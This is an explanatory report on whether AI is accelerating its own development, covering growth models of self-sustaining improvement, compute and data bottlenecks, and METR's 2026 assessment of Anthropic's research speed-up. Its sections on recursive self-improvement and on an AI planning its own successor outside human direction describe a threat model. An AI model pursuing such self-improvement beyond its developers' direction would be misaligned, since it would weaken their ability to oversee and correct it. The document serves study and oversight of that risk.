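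No real system would get that far, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the elasticities to stay constant. A total above 1 today could produce a growth spurt that ends when one link weakens. They also disagree with Good's claim that an explosion would be certain. In their model, even fully automated research slows if discoveries get harder faster than the machines get better at making them.

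In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of past progress is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find it below 1. Whether improvement sustains itself therefore depends on the loop through capability.

### What the available numbers give

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, computing power for experiments and AI systems at work into a single quantity, research effort, or *R*. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

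return to research × *ε*(*R*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, after allowing for the growing difficulty of discovery. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or about 1.

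The third term, capability's response to efficiency, needs a measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. They define *C* as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, so each extra point raises capability by the same proportion. Across models, 1% more training computation is associated with about 0.065 more points, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that 1% more efficiency has the same effect as 1% more computation.

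The remaining term, *ε*(*R*, *C*), is the response of research effort to capability. The condition is now 1 × *ε*(*R*, *C*) × 6.5 > 1, so *ε*(*R*, *C*) must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

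In a year when efficiency triples, the ECI rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. Keeping up that pace for another year takes three times the research effort. For the loop to sustain itself without more people or chips, those 7 points must triple research effort on their own, so the threshold is a rise in effort of roughly 15% per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

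4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. At 9%, a year's 7 points would raise research effort about 1.9 times, well short of the threefold rise needed. The product of the three terms is about 0.56, a little over half the threshold.

### The weakest input

The response of research effort to capability is by far the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and the 9% rests on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. The survey of those engineers also accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

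Several things suggest that 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge to estimate that the gain from coding agents is above twofold, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*. A gain of exactly twofold would give about 4% per point. Engineering is also only part of research, so making engineers four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold.

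But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If engineers became only 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and the rest of the gain came over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% a point, above the threshold. Nobody has measured the gain point by point. Cunningham and colleagues think it is increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

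The return to research is also less certain than a round 1 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, some for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and some for the whole development process. If research inputs triple every year, the estimates imply very different thresholds:

| Efficiency grows each year by | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
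|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | pretraining, the figure used above | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | whole process, 2025 estimate | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | whole process, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, even the current 9% would be enough. This doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, because the inputs have probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Dividing a 2026 figure for efficiency by an older figure for effort would overstate the return.

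Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without surveys. Older studies imply that a model one ECI point better is worth about 15 to 30% more copies of the old one. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, its research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of its research budget spent on running AI. To reach the threshold, the laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI if the figure is 30%, and slightly more than all of it if the figure is 15%. There is almost no data on the actual share.

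In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think many things could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

### When AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think a software-only acceleration is plausible. They consider a later stage, when AI systems can do all AI research. Doubling efficiency would then let a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Research effort would rise as fast as efficiency, so a return to research above 1 would be enough for progress to accelerate.

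*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which collects published figures, reports that their estimates of the return run from 1 to 4. Central estimates in the other studies range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of the ranges around them include 1. On this evidence, the return alone could be enough to sustain improvement or could fall slightly short, and the optimists' case has more support than the 9% figure suggests. But that case applies only once AI can do every part of the research and nothing other than researchers is scarce.

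### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers but no more computers, most of the researchers may be waiting for results. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments need a lot of computing power and that training a model from scratch takes months. They argue that these limits can be worked around, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

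*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computers. If it is below 1, the supply of computers eventually limits progress, and at zero the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

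Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. If the laboratories responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest that computing can substitute for staff. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would allow a software-only explosion if ideas did not get harder to find too quickly.

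But realistic experiments need more computing power as the best models grow, so Whitfill and Wu ran a second version that counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power. By that measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would soon be stuck without more computing power.

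The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Getting the proportion wrong would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

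The disagreement with Eth and Davidson is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms let the same computers run more of them. If experiments have to be near full size, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the experiment and the model by the same proportion, so a laboratory that uses the saving to build a bigger model can run no more experiments than before. Muon's spread from the NanoGPT contest to far larger models suggests that small experiments are sometimes enough.

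### Methods that need bigger models

A shortage of computing power could also limit the gains from better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing well-known improvements from a small model one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and those they took from other studies accounted for less than another tenfold.

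Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the earlier type it replaced. Their transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than their LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. They estimated the difference at about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. When they extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes that matter more at larger scale, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

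If that is right, the tripling of efficiency each year came partly from growth in computing power, and would slow if that growth stopped. That slowdown could severely weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the effect with an extreme case in which capability equals *T*, the computing power used for training, multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing.

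However, Ho and colleagues tested for this kind of scale effect in 2024 and found it negligible. The models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the largest figures come from extrapolating a trend far beyond the models tested. The study also includes no methods developed after 2023. The paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes in its main estimates that progress does not depend on scale. It notes that if progress does depend on scale, the gains available at a fixed computing budget would be larger for those whose budget is already large.

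Cunningham and colleagues consider the finding on scale conclusive for past progress but doubt that it will necessarily hold in future. Laboratories may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have ever more computers. An AI limited to a fixed number of computers would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university researchers already do, but it is unknown how quickly it would find them.

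### Data

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people count as algorithmic progress comes from better data, for example from filtering poor text out of the training set. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering probably brings a gain only once. If so, part of the past return to research can't be repeated.

They are more hopeful about the material used in later training, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring, because AI systems could help make it. Ho and colleagues' work also suggests that most new algorithms get more out of a given amount of data, which would make a shortage less serious. No laboratory publishes enough about its spending on data to show how much it matters.

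### Human judgement

If AI can do only some research tasks, the rest limit progress, just as the parts of a program that can't be sped up limit its overall speed (Amdahl's law). Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, built a model of this problem in which capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much AI work a given set of computers can produce on those tasks. Both have to rise fast enough for improvement to sustain itself, because people remain the bottleneck if only efficiency rises, and the same computers are spread over more tasks if only capability rises.

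How much the tasks still done by people limit research depends on how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. If all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, automating half of them can at most double research output. With the substitution elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, it can raise output up to about sixfold.

To estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, he used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

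| | Estimated return (must exceed 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so on these figures human judgement is not the main obstacle.

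That conclusion depends heavily on using task length as a measure of difficulty. A senior researcher might need an hour to decide which of ten ideas is worth a month of computing, yet that decision could be harder for an AI than a day of programming with automatic tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI systems that attempted whole research projects showed weaknesses in both taste and execution.

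Tadepalli finds that better data on efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than better data on all the other inputs combined. Whitfill and Cunningham instead consider the effect of capability on research the most uncertain link. They differ mostly because Tadepalli estimates that link from time horizons, and his simulations leave out the uncertainty about whether time horizons are the right measure. His model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training.

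### Low ceilings and narrow gains

Some parts of AI development have little room left to improve. If a routine already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, further optimisation can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may keep improving. Progress can therefore speed up while AI works on the parts it is good at, then stall when those parts approach their limits.

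The loop also weakens when AI can't improve every part of the process. If training has two necessary steps and AI gets better at only one, Amdahl's law limits the total gain.

Cunningham and colleagues interpret METR's NanoGPT results as showing that agents' performance levels off after a few thousand dollars of spending. But the newer models' returns fell more gradually, and those models found gains that GPT-5 had missed, which is evidence against a general ceiling.

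Gains can also fail to spread to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Whether efficiency gains can keep accelerating on their own depends only on narrow capability. AI could improve rapidly at optimising training code, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but slowly at work whose results are hard to check or for which there is little data.

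They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread if, for example, a system trying to raise its benchmark scores found an algorithm that let models learn new skills from very few examples. If it did not spread, it would affect AI itself indirectly. Useful AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In a fuller version of the model, this economic loop can help sustain acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Gains limited to optimising code would contribute much less to the economic loop than broad gains would.

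### Counting improvements cycle by cycle

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks the same question one development cycle at a time. Suppose a laboratory gets a small extra improvement in its AI. The improvement makes the next round of research more productive, but it also uses up an opportunity and leaves harder ones. Burtsev's recursive reproduction number compares the two effects:

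*R*ₐᵢ = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that gets through testing, approval and training into the next system, and *σ* is how much harder further progress becomes. A small extra gain grows from cycle to cycle if the ratio is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The ratio resembles the *k* that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors. Cunningham and colleagues' condition has the same form, dividing the strength of the feedback loop by the rate at which discovery gets harder.

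In an invented example, one improvement raises research productivity by 12% and makes further progress 10% harder, but only three quarters of the gain reaches the next system. The reproduction number is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. If the laboratory improves its testing so that 90% of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.08, crossing the threshold of 1 without a more capable model.

Self-sustaining improvement would go unnoticed at first, because the extra gain grows slowly when the reproduction number is just above 1, and each round of growth requires a new system. Suppose research becomes 20% harder each year at the current pace of progress, a development cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.1. Burtsev's formula then gives a growth rate of about 1.8% a year, so the extra gain would take 38 years to double. The gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each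 cycle, however fast the research is, so shorter cycles matter as well as more effort.

Fast progress, in turn, is no proof that a system has crossed the threshold. More researchers and computers make new discoveries arrive sooner, but they also use up the easy ones sooner, and the reproduction number stays the same. Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which difficulty rises as AI approaches a fixed limit. They measure the time to reach two levels of ability, which he labels general intelligence and superintelligence:

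| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Highest reproduction number | Years to the first level | Further years to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With feedback of 0.5, the number stays well below 1, but AI still reaches the second level about 22 years sooner than without feedback. With feedback of 3, the number rises just above 1 and falls back before AI reaches the first level, but AI keeps the lead it gained. The years are only illustrative. Burtsev chose the starting pace to match expert surveys, and nobody has measured the feedback or the growth in difficulty.

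He also shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even when each one is below it on its own. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on enough of its improvements to add 0.4 to the other's, the pair has a number of 1.1. A calculation for one company could therefore miss a loop that runs through published papers, shared code and staff who change jobs.

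Burtsev would test whether a laboratory has crossed the threshold by checking if each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research Claude does.

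## Anthropic in 2026: AI speeding up the work on its successors

Anthropic's staff use Claude to help build the next Claude. The current model writes much of the code, runs experiments and analyses results. When a better model is ready, the staff switch to it and start on its successor. The whole company, with its people, computers and models, does the improving, and each new model replaces one part of it.

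Anthropic divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. In engineering, Claude can now work out the method when people give it a goal. In research, it matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It is much worse than people at choosing goals in either field, and Anthropic regards that weakness as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

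### Code written and research led

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This percentage doesn't show how much the code matters or who decided that the company needed it. It would also be higher if Claude wrote longer programs than a person would for the same tasks.

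In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This means Claude leads the work under human supervision, a grade Anthropic calls AL4. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Lenient raters could make both percentages too high, but leniency alone would not explain the rise unless the raters or the mix of work also changed.

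Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, a percentage can't keep multiplying as it approaches 100, and the last tasks to be automated will probably include choosing goals, where Claude is weakest.

Outsiders can't check either figure, and neither measures speed. A company could automate most of its work and still build models no faster, if the remaining work limits the pace.

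### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To find out whether the pace had changed, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR is funded by donations, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) it took no payment for the work. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

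The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
- records of improvements in algorithms, data and the use of computers, both in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results
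- the computing power that went into training, the number of staff, and which people Anthropic credited with which advances
- lines of code, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team
- documents about research that AI had done by itself
- about fifteen interviews with key staff, whose agreed scope left out especially sensitive subjects

Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. METR worked from records and conversations. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

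METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether a finding depended on the removed material. METR also warned that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on much of the argument about its cause.

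### A doubling, give or take a lot

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company can calculate even for models it never sells. METR saw three recent models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR could put such models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day each became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

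Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread that replots METR's chart, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's own comparison, that benchmark progress in the past year equalled progress in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

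Other ways of doing the calculation give quite different answers:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

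Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

Those assumptions matter because the index puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, so someone has to decide how much a point gained near the top is worth compared with one lower down. If the scale stretches the hard end, recent models appear to improve faster. METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether progress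 sped up slightly or nearly tripled in pace.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the old trend look flatter than it was and exaggerate the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison with other companies would be misleading.

METR's judgement of "about twice" also rests on evidence that the public can't see. The team was not unanimous, and the result surprised some members. METR had expected little change, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German reprint of the assessment. METR reasoned that progress depends on ever more computing power and meets diminishing returns, so a marked acceleration would probably need some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had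 expected AI to speed up the work by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The doubling applies to tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR acknowledges that the index focuses on work that is easy to check, so it may overstate improvement in general. METR also lists reasons the figure could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

### A jump, a steeper slope or a late start

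A single large step can make scores rise faster for a while. Claude Mythos Preview, a larger class of model than Opus, was 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the same line, within the margin of error. A reader might reasonably have concluded from these results that Anthropic had built one unusually big model and that its research had not sped up.

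The newer unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because they keep rising above the old line. But both explanations may be partly right. On dprkay's charts, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. That acceleration is within METR's interval, but smaller than a doubling.

A more serious challenge accepts that Anthropic's scores began rising faster but disputes the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that the growth rate of the industry's best scores had already doubled in 2024. OpenAI drove that change, which coincided with the first reasoning models. These models learn through large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth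 rate rose by about the same factor. Each company has therefore sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have been late to get the same benefit from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI gives this some support. On three measures of capability, it found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit best, with the reasoning models making a one-off jump and improving two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI cautions that several changes happened within a few months of each other, so it can't say which was responsible.

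If Anthropic caught up on a training method, its scores should have changed slope once and then risen in a straight line. If AI is speeding up the research, the slope should keep getting steeper as Claude takes on more of the work. The recent rises that METR mentions favour the second explanation, but most of the evidence for them is hidden, and scattered scores from a single year of models are too little to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

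### Dividing the credit

METR is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. Such growth would have made scores rise faster, because extra computing power makes models better, but METR ruled it out using Anthropic's figures for each area of training. Growth at the old rate may still produce much of the yearly progress, but it can't explain why the progress got faster.

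The remaining possible causes of the acceleration are AI, extra staff, better ideas and other ways of using computers. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now try far more. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

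METR thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, meaning 80% of the extra progress rather than of all progress. If Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as before, a simple division of the credit implies that it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls the 80% figure a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and some of the evidence for it is in the material that Anthropic cut.

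Anthropic's staff put their own gains much higher. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and individual productivity is different from the company's rate of progress.

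In an earlier experiment, METR gave 16 experienced programmers real tasks on software projects they knew well and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, a Japanese article about the study. The slowdown figure is out of date because the programmers used tools from early 2025, but the gap between how fast they felt and how fast they worked is the reason to doubt the polls.

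Staff surveys can mislead in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are compatible in principle. Suppose AI makes a fraction *p* of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest alone. By Amdahl's law, the whole then goes

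1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/12)

times as fast, which equals 2 when *p* is about 55%. The other 45% would be whatever AI doesn't shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Making the first 55% infinitely fast would only raise the total gain to 2.2 times, so most further acceleration would have to come from the slow part. This is only an illustration, since the twelvefold figure deserves little trust.

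### What this does to the 9% estimate

METR found that progress had sped up, but this doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic's staff, chips and other inputs are still growing, so its record can't show what would happen if they stopped growing.

The finding bears on the weakest number in the growth model, the gain in research productivity of about 9% per index point, against a threshold of about 15%. The 9% came from engineers' opinions, spread over 16 points. METR's doubling comes largely from test scores, which are better evidence. But it describes how fast the models improve, while the growth model depends on how much research effort AI adds.

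Converting one into the other takes two assumptions. The first is how strongly progress responds to effort. If doubling the effort doubles the pace, then doubling the pace over 16 points means multiplying effort by 2^(1/16) = 1.044 for each point, an increase of about 4%. But researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and so do AI agents, so doubling the pace may take more than twice the effort. If it takes four times the effort, the figure is 9% again.

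The second assumption is that the computing power used for training, which also raises scores, kept growing at the same rate. Suppose it tripled every year. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that adds about 7 points a year, if the two indices have roughly the same scale. Better methods then supplied the other 8 of the old 15 points a year. Scores now rise by 29 points a year, so better methods must supply the other 22, or 2.75 times as many as before.

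| What sped up | If effort and pace rise together | If effort must rise by the square of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| All progress, 2 times | 4.4% a point | 9.1% a point |
| Progress from better methods, 2.75 times | 6.5% a point | 13.5% a point |

All four results are below 15%, though the last is close. They are calculated as if AI caused the whole acceleration, and they spread the gain over only 16 points, although the latest internal models are stronger than that. Correcting either would lower the results. But if most of the gain came from the last few points, the current effect would be larger than any of these averages. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, and could be as low as 7% if the returns to research are higher than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

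The 9% still looks reasonable, for somewhat better reasons than before. METR's finding makes it hard to argue that better models have almost no effect on AI research, but it can't show whether the effect is strong enough for the loop to run without additional inputs.

METR's conclusion about training does not cover inference computing, the power AI companies use to run models rather than train them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, notes in a personal capacity in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the companies have enormously increased their inference computing. Claude's programming, experiment design and data analysis all depend on it. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running ten times as much Claude, the speed-up would be real, but it would depend on being able to buy ever more chips. Ball also mentions sceptics who attribute Anthropic's growth to spending on computing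 power that is growing even faster. METR saw figures for spending on agents, and publishing them would help more than publishing most of the other missing evidence.

METR found no evidence of a significant obstacle that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic also cut the analysis behind the conclusion. The blogger thezvi concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding is compatible with that, but it is weak support for such a specific date.

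### A factor of two, in private and in public

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic credited Claude with a "large majority" of merged code in its August risk report and said that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the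 acceleration under way at the time.

The distinction matters because Anthropic has promised to treat its models differently once certain thresholds are crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A few days before METR's reports appeared, Anthropic amended the documents for its planned share offering, disclosing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not speaking for the whole team, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already met the definition.

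A measurement whose interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 would let a company judge itself just below the threshold. A rule that takes effect when the plausible range includes 2 would be easier for outsiders to enforce, and Anthropic would have been over that threshold in August.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. AI is speeding up the research, he said, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full reply. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and because publishing what drives the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster,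 which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised a separate Anthropic report within weeks on the speed of its progress, including where the company stands against its own policy.

The roadmap argument is strong for training methods but weaker for totals, such as how much Anthropic spends on running Claude compared with a year ago, because a rival would learn little from them about how to copy the results. Brinsa is more concerned about delay, since a model can spend months inside the company helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. As generations get shorter, outsiders have less time to react to each one. Thezvi welcomed the access that METR received and accepted the cuts in exchange, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

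### Who chooses the tasks

Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input for making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion. Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and develop its successor on its own, which Ball believes has never happened. He thinks METR has found good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of the strong kind. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify those tasks to meet objectives that managers set.

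METR's interviews support him on this point. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish also takes the assessment to have found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

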